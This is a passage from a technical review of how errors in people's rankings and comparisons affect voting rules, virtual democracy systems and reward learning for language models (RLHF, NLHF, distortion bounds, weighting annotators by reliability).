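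Council elections in about 1,200 Polish cities, where the researchers treated each constituency as a ballot that ranks the parties, were much more secure than Formula 1 seasons. The average threshold was 0.78 for the elections and 0.36 for Formula 1. In both datasets, the winner's lead was an imperfect guide to security. For example, the 2010 Formula 1 champion won by six points but was easier to unseat than the 2016 champion, who won by five. A developer who has full rankings would therefore learn more about how secure the winner is by adding simulated errors to those rankings than by looking at the winning margin.

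### Predictions that vote

Virtual democracy trains a model of each person's preferences on their answers to example questions. When a new decision comes up, the models predict how each person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predictions. Every ballot is an estimate, so some pairs of options will be in the wrong order.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed this approach for self-driving cars whose brakes fail. They used data from the Moral Machine website, where 1.3 million visitors had made 18 million choices about which of two groups a car should spare. Their method is to collect comparisons, fit a model of each person's utilities, average these models into one, and apply a voting rule to the rankings that the average model implies.

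The averaging step makes the choice of voting rule almost irrelevant. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest utility in the average model wins or ties for first under plurality, Borda, Copeland and any other rule that treats all voters and options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Rules disagree when voters fall into camps with different rankings, but averaging merges those camps into a single model.

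Each person's model estimated the weights of 23 features from only about 14 comparisons. The researchers believed that much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers would cancel out. In a simulation with 20 voters whose preferences they knew, the Borda winner based on learned models matched the true Borda winner 84% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92% after 100. They couldn't run this test on the Moral Machine data because nobody knows the visitors' true preferences. They could only check the averaging step, which gave the same winner as Borda applied to the separate models in 98% of cases with two options and 95% with ten.

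*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a smaller project that kept individual models separate. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Its dispatchers found recipients for more than 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the food. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and time since the last donation. For each new donation, 23 models rank all eligible recipients, the Borda rule combines the rankings, and a dispatcher chooses from the top twelve.

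The researchers tested 14 of the learned models on 50 new comparisons each. According to *WeBuildAI*, the models predicted between 56% and 94% of the answers correctly, with an average of 83%. Participants had also written explicit scoring rules, and for the person whose model scored 56%, these rules predicted 80% of the answers. Another participant chose scoring rules that were 76% accurate over a learned model that was 90% accurate, because he trusted his principles more than his own case-by-case answers. A failed prediction may therefore reflect either a bad model or an answer that the person would not stand by.

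Participants gave the groups unequal weight. The three staff members together have 46% of the vote, so each has about as much weight as five recipient organisations. Because of these unequal weights, independent errors cancel less. If all 23 models are equally noisy, they average out errors only about as well as 12 equally weighted models would.

In a test on 1,760 past donations, the system spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had and cut the median distance from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The test did not show whether the participants would have made the same choices if they had ranked the recipients themselves.

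### What the theorems guarantee

Kahng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the food system, asked which voting rules give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones. They assume that each predicted ranking is drawn independently from a Mallows model centered on that person's true ranking, with the same $\phi$ for everyone. They consider the Mallows model a good fit because it describes errors in terms of pairs, and the learned models are trained and tested on pairs.

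Their first theorem uses a measure of accuracy $p$, the probability that a prediction keeps a person's top option above the one that the person ranks in place $\kappa$. (They include $\kappa$ because a model that was right about 90% of neighbouring pairs would almost never be wrong about options 30 places apart, which seems too optimistic.) For every $p > 1/2$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a constant $T$ with the following property. Take any number of voters $n$ and of options, at least two of each, and any true profile. If the average Borda score of $x$ is at least $2s$ higher than that of $y$, where $s \ge T\kappa\log\kappa$, then

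$$P(\text{Borda ranks } x \text{ above } y \text{ on the predicted ballots}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon^n.$$

The constant depends only on $p$ and $\varepsilon$, so if the gap is wide enough, the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

The proof relies on options rarely moving far under Mallows noise. The chance that an option rises at least $s$ places on a given ballot is at most $\phi^s/(1-\phi)$, however many options there are, and the same limit applies to falls. When scores are averaged over many ballots, a change of $s$ in an option's score becomes very unlikely. Two options whose scores start $2s$ apart can't trade places unless at least one score changes by $s$ or more.

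This guarantee is weak for short lists. With many voters and $\phi = 0.8$, the bound in the proof only becomes useful when the two options are about 60 places apart on average, so it gives no useful guarantee for a choice among ten. Kahng and colleagues also simulated 100 voters and 40 options. When the true rankings clustered around a single ranking and $\phi$ was 0.3 or less, the errors never reversed the order of two options. At $\phi = 0.9$, they reversed the closest pairs nearly half the time. At every noise level, reversals became rarer as the Borda gap grew, even when the voters came from two opposed groups. However, the simulations covered only Borda, so they don't show that it does better than other rules in ordinary elections.

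The second theorem is about pairwise-majority consistent rules, such as Kemeny and Copeland. It holds for any $\phi$ strictly between 0 and 1, any number of options from three upwards and any $\delta > 0$. For every large enough electorate, there is a true profile in which the pairwise majorities all agree with one ranking and each leads by at least a fixed share of the voters. Yet with probability at least $1-\delta$, the majorities on the predicted ballots all agree with a different ranking, so every pairwise-majority consistent rule returns that ranking instead.

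This shows that such profiles exist, but not that they are common. Kahng and colleagues point out that the theorems also measure leads in different units. An option can beat a rival by a large majority and still have a lower Borda score.

### How a 60% majority disappears

A profile similar to the one in their proof shows how this happens. Ten options run from *a* to *j*. In a large group of voters, 60% rank them in alphabetical order. The other 40% rank *b* to *i* in alphabetical order, followed by *a* and then *j*. Option *a* beats every rival by at least 60 to 40, so it wins under Copeland and Kemeny, but Borda elects *b*.

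Under Mallows noise, two options that are $d$ places apart on the true ballot keep their order with probability

$$\frac{d+1}{1-\phi^{\,d+1}} - \frac{d}{1-\phi^{\,d}},$$

which is $1/(1+\phi)$ for neighbours. At $\phi = 0.8$ this gives 0.56 for neighbours and 0.78 for options eight places apart. Among the 60%, *a* and *b* are neighbours, so only 56% of their ballots still put *a* ahead. Among the 40%, *b* starts eight places above *a*, and errors put *a* ahead on 22% of ballots. The total share for *a* is

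$$0.6 \times 0.56 + 0.4 \times 0.22 \approx 0.42.$$

The 60% majority for *a* has become a 58% majority for *b*. Adding voters makes this reversal more certain. *a* keeps its majority over *b* about 3% of the time in a group of 100, and almost never in a group of 1,000. On average, *a* also loses to *c* and *d*, which leaves it fourth in the majority ranking.

Although each ballot's errors are random, they turn the votes of the 60% almost into coin tosses and leave most votes of the 40% intact. As a result, each voter in the smaller group moves the count between *a* and *b* about five times as much as each voter in the larger group. This makes the majority count behave much like a Borda count, which gives voters in the smaller group eight times as much weight even without errors, because it counts the places between the two options.

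The Borda scores, in average points per voter, shrink towards the middle but stay in order:

| Option | True ballots | After errors |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| *c* | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| *a* | 5.8 | 5.0 |

Much less noise would reverse the majority. Option *a* loses its lead over *b* once $\phi$ exceeds 0.2. At that level, errors reverse only about 5% of all pairs on a ballot. In the food project, Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the predictions at about 90%. If a model of these voters predicted 90% of random pairs correctly, $\phi$ would be about 0.36 and the recorded share for *a* would be 44%.

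Borda can fail in the same way when the gap between two options is small. Suppose there are ten options, $\phi = 0.5$ and everyone ranks *y* third, while 52% rank *x* first and 48% rank it fifth. On the true ballots, *x* averages 7.08 points and *y* averages 7. Errors reduce the scores of top places the most, so *x*'s expected average falls to 6.53 and *y*'s to 6.60, and adding voters doesn't correct the order.

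### Consistent or accurate

In the example with *a* and *b*, Borda gives the same winner before and after the errors, but only because the errors favour the option that already won under Borda. Whether that winner is the right one depends on the target. If the aim is to recover what each rule would have produced from perfect ballots, Borda succeeds and Copeland fails. If the right winner is the option that a majority prefers to every other, *a* should win. Borda is then wrong both times, while Copeland gives the right winner on the true ballots and the same wrong winner as Borda on the noisy ones.

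A third possible aim is the highest total benefit. If each place on a ballot is worth the same amount, *b* is better by 2.6 places per voter, so Borda picks the better option and the noise has pushed Copeland towards it. If people care only about getting their first choice, *a* satisfies 60% of them and *b* 40%. The rankings are the same in both cases, so they can't show which option has the higher total benefit.

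A developer who wants the majority's favourite could ask people directly about the two leading options instead of relying on predictions. Occasional mistakes would then narrow the majority for *a* without reversing it, if both sides make them about equally often. But people who see little difference between *a* and *b* may answer more carelessly, and then the majority could disappear in a direct vote too.

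### Predictions that err in the same direction

The same imbalance arises when a model predicts one group's preferences more accurately than another's. Suppose 55% of people prefer option A and 45% prefer B, and the model predicts the first group correctly 70% of the time and the second 95%. The predicted vote for A is then 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.05, or 41%, so B wins. Borda, Copeland and plurality all reduce to simple majority when there are two options, so switching between them can't help. The accuracy of the food system's learned models varied by more than the 25 percentage points in this example, but the published figures cover too few people to show whether the models were less accurate for one side of a disagreement than the other.

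The more recent approach uses language models as "digital twins" to answer as a particular person would. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a doctoral thesis, tests whether twins can recover a person's preferences about policy proposals that the person has not yet evaluated. Twins can make the same mistake about nearly everyone. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's workplace preferences with their twins' answers and found that the twins overestimated how much people valued sustainability, collaboration and transparent leadership, and underestimated how much they valued career development.

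The theorem about Borda does not cover such errors, because it assumes that each prediction errs independently around the person's true ranking. If *x* leads *y* by half a Borda point on average and every twin places *y* one position too high, *y* beats *x* by at least half a point on average, however many twins vote.

Some voting rules may still be less affected by the errors of language models than others. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes a study that used more than 50,000 AI personas to vote in place of people who abstained. It covered 363 scenarios of national elections and participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. The standard budgeting method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Fairer alternatives include equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects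 they support. Results under these alternatives changed less when the personas misjudged voters. In the underlying study, *Generative AI voting* (2024), the personas were better at restoring projects that had lost because of abstentions than at removing projects that had won because of them. Success was again measured by consistency, meaning agreement with the result that full turnout would have produced under the same method.

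### Why studies disagree about Borda and Copeland

Boehmer and colleagues rank Copeland among the most robust rules, while Kahng and colleagues prove that it can fail in cases where Borda does not. In Heilman's simulations, Copeland was the least stable of five rules. The worst-case bounds for a single swap were poor for both Copeland and Borda. These results are compatible because the studies differ in four respects.

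The second theorem of Kahng and colleagues relies on a profile in which many voters slightly prefer one option and a large minority strongly ranks it low. In the example with *a* and *b*, Copeland's winner has a threshold of only about 0.1 by the measure of Boehmer and colleagues, compared with an average of 0.4 even in random elections. When all the ballots scatter around one ranking, majorities and Borda scores favour the same options, so such conflicts don't arise. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) simulated that case with 1,000 voters and seven options, and the two rules recovered the central ranking almost equally well at every noise level. The poor one-swap bounds come from profiles that are exactly tied, which are the opposite extreme.

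Plurality was the most stable rule in Heilman's study and the least stable in Boehmer and colleagues'. The starting profiles can't fully explain this difference, since both studies included elections with completely random ballots. The studies also used different types of error. Heilman replaced a few whole ballots, which weakens first-place counts and Borda scores equally. Boehmer and colleagues used Mallows errors, which make small changes to nearly all ballots. With ten options and $\phi = 0.5$, these errors change the first choice on half of the ballots. The correlation between true and recorded first places falls to about 0.45, while the correlation between true and recorded Borda points is still about 0.80. Plurality therefore looks stable when a few people answer at random but unstable when everyone makes small errors.

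Copeland scores are small whole numbers, so ties for first place are common. Boehmer and colleagues count every tied option as a winner, so an original winner that drops into a tie has not lost. None of the 40 swaps that leave *c* tied with *b* in the hundred-voter profile would therefore count against Copeland, whereas breaking ties at random would produce a new winner half the time. Copeland's narrow advantage over Borda in these simulations may depend on how ties are counted.

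Boehmer and colleagues test only whether the winner stays the same, and Kahng and colleagues test whether each pair of options keeps its order. Both compare a rule's result with its result before errors were added. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) instead compares the winner's average utility with the highest average utility any option could have provided. The worst-case ratio between the two is called distortion. When people choose between options with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model, the paper proves the same upper bound for Copeland and Borda, and in the worst cases the distortion of both comes close to the choice consistency $\beta$ as $\beta$ grows. Copeland does much better than Borda in older research, where voters choose without error and how bad an option is for a voter is measured by its distance from that voter's position.

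## Theory of learning from noisy comparisons

In standard RLHF, developers pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to them without identifying who gave which answer. How often a person errs then affects how much their preferences count, even if the errors favour neither response.

### What the fit does with pooled answers

Suppose people have compared $m$ responses to one prompt, and write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry model with a single reward function $r$ gives the whole set of answers the likelihood

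$$\prod \sigma\bigl(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\bigr),$$

with one factor for each comparison in which someone chose $y^+$ over $y^-$. Maximising this is the same as minimising the training loss given earlier, which is minus its logarithm. (The choice consistency $\beta$ has disappeared because the fit absorbs it into the scale of $r$.)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. This means that every response must win as often in the fitted model as it did in the data. If developers sample all pairs equally often and $W(y)$ is the share of its comparisons that $y$ wins, then

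$$W(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\bigl(r(y) - r(z)\bigr).$$

Adding the constant $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ for a comparison of $y$ with itself makes the sum the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. A response with a higher $W$ therefore has a higher reward. $W$ is the Borda score divided by its maximum.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that the ranking by Borda score holds whatever the "hidden context", their term for anything that influences an answer but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

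In the hundred-voter profile, *b* wins 61.75% of its comparisons and *c* wins 61%, so the reward model ranks *b* first even though *c* beats every rival. Some developers treat minority answers as noise and replace all the answers on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks *c* first, so this apparent data cleaning changes the voting rule.

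Reversing a share $\varepsilon$ of all answers at random turns each $W$ into $(1-2\varepsilon)W + \varepsilon$. This shrinks the differences between responses but keeps their order as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With enough data, the fit therefore loses accuracy gradually as $\varepsilon$ increases.

It is less stable when the set of responses changes. Suppose the data also contain a close paraphrase of *e*, which every voter ranks next to *e*. Of the 100 voters, 60 prefer *c* to *e* and 52 prefer *b* to *e*, so the scores become 304 for *c* and 299 for *b*. Now *c* comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but someone has to decide how close two responses must be to count as near-copies.

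The Borda result also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently, but a real reward model computes all its rewards from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues prove that a linear reward model can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, because a better fit on other comparisons outweighs the error on that pair.

Borda scores can differ sharply from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model fitted to users' comparisons therefore gives higher scores to responses that leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and hurts a few badly. If users had instead rated how much each response was worth to them, a least-squares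 fit to the ratings would have recovered the average utility.

### How mistakes reveal strength of preference

If the students never made mistakes, their comparisons would not show how strong their preferences were, because a slight preference and a desperate one would produce the same answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with slight preferences err more often, so the pooled data contain some information about preference strength.

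Suppose 60% of people value A at 0.1 more than B, and 40% value B at 0.9 more than A. On average, people value B at 0.3 more than A. The table shows how many people choose A.

| Choice consistency $\beta$ | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| No errors | 60% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 49% |

B wins once $\beta$ falls below about 16, because the 60% are then close to guessing while the 40% still choose reliably. Mallows errors had the same effect in the previous section, where they turned a 60% majority for *a* into a 58% majority for *b*. The errors are harmful if the goal is to choose the majority's favourite, but useful if the goal is to choose the option with the highest average utility, because they provide information that accurate answers would not.

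When $\beta$ is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the relevant range, and

$$P(x \text{ over } y) - \tfrac12 \approx \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\bigl(U(x) - U(y)\bigr),$$

where $U$ is average utility. The majority then always favours the option with the higher average. But its lead shrinks along with $\beta$, so detecting it takes more data. To find that B is ahead with 95% reliability takes about 50 comparisons at $\beta = 2$ and about 12,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

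### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much average utility is lost because the logistic curve is nonlinear. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same $\beta$, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility actually delivered.

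If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This equals the logistic curve's slope at zero, $\tfrac14$, divided by its average slope between 0 and $\beta$, $\ell = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. It is close to 1 when $\beta$ is small and close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large.

The proof constructs a population whose answers don't show which option is best. Let $\beta = 4.6$, so a person choosing between their best and worst possible options errs 1% of the time. Suppose 2.3% of people value option *a* at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value *a* at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The minority's reliable votes for *a* exactly balance the majority's nearly random votes against it, so every pair splits 50–50. Option *a* provides 2.34 times the average utility of any other,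 but no method can identify it from these answers, and a guess among many options will almost always miss it.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches this floor. It sets up a game between two policies instead of using a reward score. A policy is a rule that gives each response a probability. Each policy produces a response, and its payoff is the share of people who prefer that response minus the share who prefer the other. Training aims for the equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average.

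For a fixed list of options, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, that option gets all the probability. In the 23-voter cycle from the first section, where 12 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A, the rule chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

The guarantee follows from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines above and below it, which gives

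$$P(x \text{ over } y) - \tfrac12 \le \beta\bigl(\tfrac14\,U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\bigr).$$

Let $x$ come from the NLHF policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility. NLHF does not lose to any policy on average, so the left side averages at least zero. The best average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times NLHF's, which is the floor.

By the same argument, if recording errors change the vote share in every comparison by at most $\eta$, the guaranteed average utility falls by at most $4\eta/\beta$. At $\beta = 4.6$, errors of one percentage point lower the guarantee by at most 0.009 on the scale from 0 to 1, even if they all favour the same response. But small errors can still change the policy abruptly and give users quite different responses. If one of the 12 votes for A over B is a mistake and the correct vote is for B, then B beats both rivals, and its probability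 should be 1 instead of 7/11.

Without a limit on how far training can move the model, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. The proof for Borda has to apply the straight-line bound twice, so its upper limit is the square of the floor, which grows like $\beta^2/4$. At $\beta = 4.6$, distortion is guaranteed to be at most 2.34 for NLHF and 5.5 for RLHF. Gölz and colleagues also found populations in which Borda's distortion is close to $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, behaves exactly like RLHF in this analysis.

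### Exponential loss and its cause

RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the model close to the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and people value three responses as follows:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,999 people in 5,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 person in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose also that *c* is so common in the data that almost every comparison involving *a* or *b* is against *c*. Both *a* and *b* nearly always lose, but *b* wins about 25 comparisons in 100,000, mostly because of its few supporters, and *a* wins about 22. The fit therefore gives *b* a slightly higher reward than *a*.

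This would not matter if the model could learn to produce *c*, which has the highest reward. But if the reference model almost never produces *c* and training can make only small changes to it, probability can shift only between *a* and *b*. Training then moves nearly all of the probability to *b*, which gives people 500 times less utility on average than *a*. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$. NLHF keeps its earlier guarantee when compared with the best policy under the same limit.

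The loss is smaller at lower values of $\beta$. With the same utilities and $\beta = 4.6$, *b* overtakes *a* once the minority reaches about 1.2% of the population, and at that point *b* gives people about an eighth of the average utility that *a* does.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the reference model produces, and is not a basic property of RLHF. In the example, *c* dominates the data but is almost absent from the model's output. The new analysis also adds reward clipping, which limits how extreme a reward can be. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

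*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* measures the mismatch between the data and the model's outputs by $B$, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two. If a response makes up half the data but only one in 20,000 of the model's outputs, this logarithm is 9.2. In a case the paper calls representative, distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, distortion is proportional to $\beta$, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible method. A lay summary of the paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

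A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses from the model about to be trained. An old dataset of other models' responses is more likely to concentrate on responses that model rarely produces.

### Why noisier answers are not a goal

The guarantees get worse as $\beta$ rises. With utilities fixed on a scale from 0 to 1, a high $\beta$ can mean either that annotators make few errors or that the options differ greatly in value to people, so the worse guarantees are not a reason to prefer careless annotators. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in value, and that either change reduces a 90% chance of a correct label to 75%.

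Errors also help only when people make them more often on close calls. Suppose people in the 60–40 example answered without error, and a developer replaced half of their answers with coin tosses. A's share would fall from 60% to 55%, whether the minority's preferences were strong or weak. Adding random labels therefore can't reveal how strongly people feel.

Richer questions are a better way to learn this. Halpern and colleagues review several studies in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full mix of preferences in the population, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. Asking for the best of three options can identify almost as much, and the time a person takes to answer also helps show how strong their preference is. But extra answers don't help every method. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with several comparisons per person, the floor still applies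 to any rule that never gives more than an equal share of the probability to an option that loses to every rival. Borda and NLHF are both such rules.

### When one group errs more than another

All of these guarantees assume that everyone has the same $\beta$. Suppose instead that 40% of people prefer response *x* and have $\beta = 4$, while 60% prefer *y* and have $\beta = 1$, perhaps because they are working in a second language. The difference in utility between the responses is 1 for everyone. Response *y* then has both the majority and the higher average utility, but *x* wins the comparisons:

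$$0.4\,\sigma(4) + 0.6\,\sigma(-1) = 0.393 + 0.161 \approx 0.55.$$

A person who chooses correctly with probability $p$ moves the expected margin by $2p-1$. The shift is 0.96 for someone in the smaller group, who is right 98% of the time, and 0.46 for someone in the larger group, who is right 73% of the time. Each member of the smaller group therefore counts about twice as much as a member of the larger group. The larger group would win only if its accuracy rose above 82%.

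The errors are random and favour neither response within any one person's answers, yet collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong result more certain. Changing the aggregation rule, even to NLHF, doesn't help, just as it didn't help with the unequally accurate predictions in the previous section.

This result may not be wrong. The larger group would give the same answers if its members were as careful as the others, with $\beta = 4$, but cared only a quarter as much. In that case *x* would have the higher average utility, 0.40 compared with 0.15. If some people's consistency multiplied by their strength of preference is four times that of others, the fit gives them about twice the influence. That is too much if they are only more careful, but if they care four times as much and the target is average utility, it is too little.

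### Estimating each person's noise

One remedy is to give each person $i$ their own consistency $\beta_i$, so that the chance of choosing A over B becomes $\sigma(\beta_i(r(A)-r(B)))$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites several studies that do this, but notes that one number per person can't show how someone's reliability varies with context. For example, a doctor might judge medical answers more carefully than poems.

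This formula assumes that everyone shares the reward function $r$, so it treats disagreement as error. In the example, with enough answers per person and no negative values of $\beta_i$, the best fit puts *x* above *y* and gives the larger group, 60% of the population, a consistency of zero. This treats their answers as random and gives them no weight. If negative values are allowed, the model can instead describe them as people who tend to choose what they like less.

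*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a more detailed model. Each annotator has a table of how often they give each label when a particular label is correct. The method alternates between estimating these tables and estimating the true preference on each comparison, then gives more reliable data more weight in training. It suits questions with a correct answer, but it also assumes that each comparison has one true preference.

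Asking a person the same question more than once measures their consistency without comparing them with anyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues propose combining several such measures, including whether answers stay the same after a delay, a change in wording and a change in order, and then giving inconsistent annotators less weight in the training loss. In the example, this makes the problem worse. People in the smaller group would give the same answer twice 96% of the time, and people in the larger group 61% of the time. Weighting by those figures raises *x*'s share from 55% to 64%.

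Whether careless people should get less weight or more depends on what is being estimated. If there is a shared truth, each answer is evidence in proportion to its author's $\beta$, so a careful person in this example should count four times as much as a careless one. If the aim is to find what the majority truly prefers, each answer needs a weight of $1/(2p-1)$, which gives a careless person about twice the weight of a careful one and restores the 60–40 majority for *y*. This weighting also magnifies the random variation in the careless group's answers, so it needs more data, and it becomes unusable as $p$ approaches one half. Training losses that correct for a known error rate make a similar adjustment, often with one rate for everyone.

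Both corrections require knowing which answers came from the same person. *PEBS* (2026) uses stable identifiers to adjust each rater's scale and offset, and shrinks the individual estimates to avoid overfitting to a few answers.

A more thorough approach is to estimate each person's preferences separately and then combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. But its model assumes everyone's answers are equally noisy, so a careless person appears to have weak preferences. In the example, it would estimate a utility difference of 4 for each member of the smaller group and 1 for each member of the larger one, and the average would favour *x* even more strongly than the pooled fit does. Rescaling everyone's utilities to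 the same range would favour *y*, but that assumes everyone cares equally.

A developer who can serve different responses to different people may not need to settle the question. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend NLHF's guarantee to every group in a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF. Their theorem assumes a common $\beta$, but if the developer could identify the two groups in the example, each could get its own favourite. Errors would narrow the majority within each group without letting one group outvote the other.

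### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*The Sign Estimator*, 2025) try to recover average utility without tracking individuals. They show that, when features follow a normal distribution, the standard fit produces a weighted average of people's preferences that gives less weight to people with more predictable choices. They conclude that the standard fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences. But by their own formula, a person's influence levels off instead of vanishing as their preferences get stronger, much as it would if each person had one vote.

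Their estimator replaces the logistic loss with a count of the comparisons that the reward model orders wrongly. This count depends only on the sign of the difference in reward, not its size, so minimizing it makes the reward model agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible.

This method recovers the order of average utilities if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person who likes a response more than average, another must like it less than average by the same amount. The majority and the average then favour the same response. The method also assumes that everyone's comparisons are equally noisy.

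Neither assumption holds in the example with unequal noise, where the sign estimator would still choose *x* because *x* wins 55% of comparisons. The estimator would also fail in a case the paper uses against the standard fit, where 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. With only two options, both methods follow the majority of recorded answers.

The sign estimator's advantage appears when one set of parameters has to fit many different comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used a language model to simulate the preferences of 200 people over 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses, based on their answers to about 500 survey questions. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° with the standard fit to 41° with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs ordered wrongly fell from about 12% to 8%. The simulated preferences were not symmetric,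 so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. But all the simulated people chose with the same level of noise, so the experiment did not test unequal error rates.

The estimator also learns more slowly. Its proven error bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

### Reward models with a spread

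Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a distribution of possible utilities for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that people may disagree or may have been following conflicting instructions. They tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the model detected the conflict. Penalising responses with a wide distribution also made the model much less likely to favour the output of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

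A common version gives each response a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The chance that a person prefers the first of two responses is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale of either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this by adding two coarse labels for each response, which record whether it is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one.

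Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Its mean and standard deviation must then both be 1, since half of a normal distribution lies above the mean and 84% lies above the point one standard deviation below it. In the experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so any systematic error in those judges would affect the scale.

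Even with the scale settled, the standard deviation combines disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency. A normal distribution also has a single peak, so it poorly describes a population with two opposed camps. In the example with *x* and *y*, a wide distribution could lead a developer to suspect that the 55% hides a conflict, but it would not show that the larger group's answers were less reliable.

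### Near-certain preferences

A reward model also has to predict comparisons that nobody made, and these predictions can be very sensitive to small errors in near-unanimous comparisons. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers a model that has learned how options *i* and *j* each compare with a third option *k*, and uses this to predict how *i* and *j* compare with each other.

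In the paper's example, people choose *i* over *k* 99% of the time and *k* over *j* 2% of the time. Two training runs produce models with slightly different values for the first figure, 99.99% and 98.01%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model predicts that people will choose *i* over *j* 99.5% of the time (the paper gives 96%), and the second predicts 50%.

The model adds differences in reward, and when a probability is close to 100%, a small change in it requires a large change in the reward difference. A probability of 98.01% corresponds to a reward difference of 3.9, and 99.99% to a difference of 9.2. Around 50%, a change of two percentage points would move the difference by less than 0.1.

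Labelling errors can have the same effect. Suppose people prefer *i* to *k* 99.99% of the time and *j* to *k* 98% of the time. If annotators reverse 1% of the labels on both pairs, the predicted share who prefer *i* to *j* falls from 99.5% to 75%. If they instead reverse 3% of the labels on the first pair and none on the second, *i* appears to be preferred to *k* only 97% of the time, and the model predicts that most people will prefer *j* to *i*. Comparing *i* and *j* directly would avoid this, because the fit would no longer depend on a few mistakes in comparisons that almost everyone answers the same way.

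## Repeated measurements of the same people

The damage from errors depends on how often people answer wrongly and on which questions. Researchers can estimate both by asking the same person the same question again, a design called test-retest, but few do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

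### What a second answer can show

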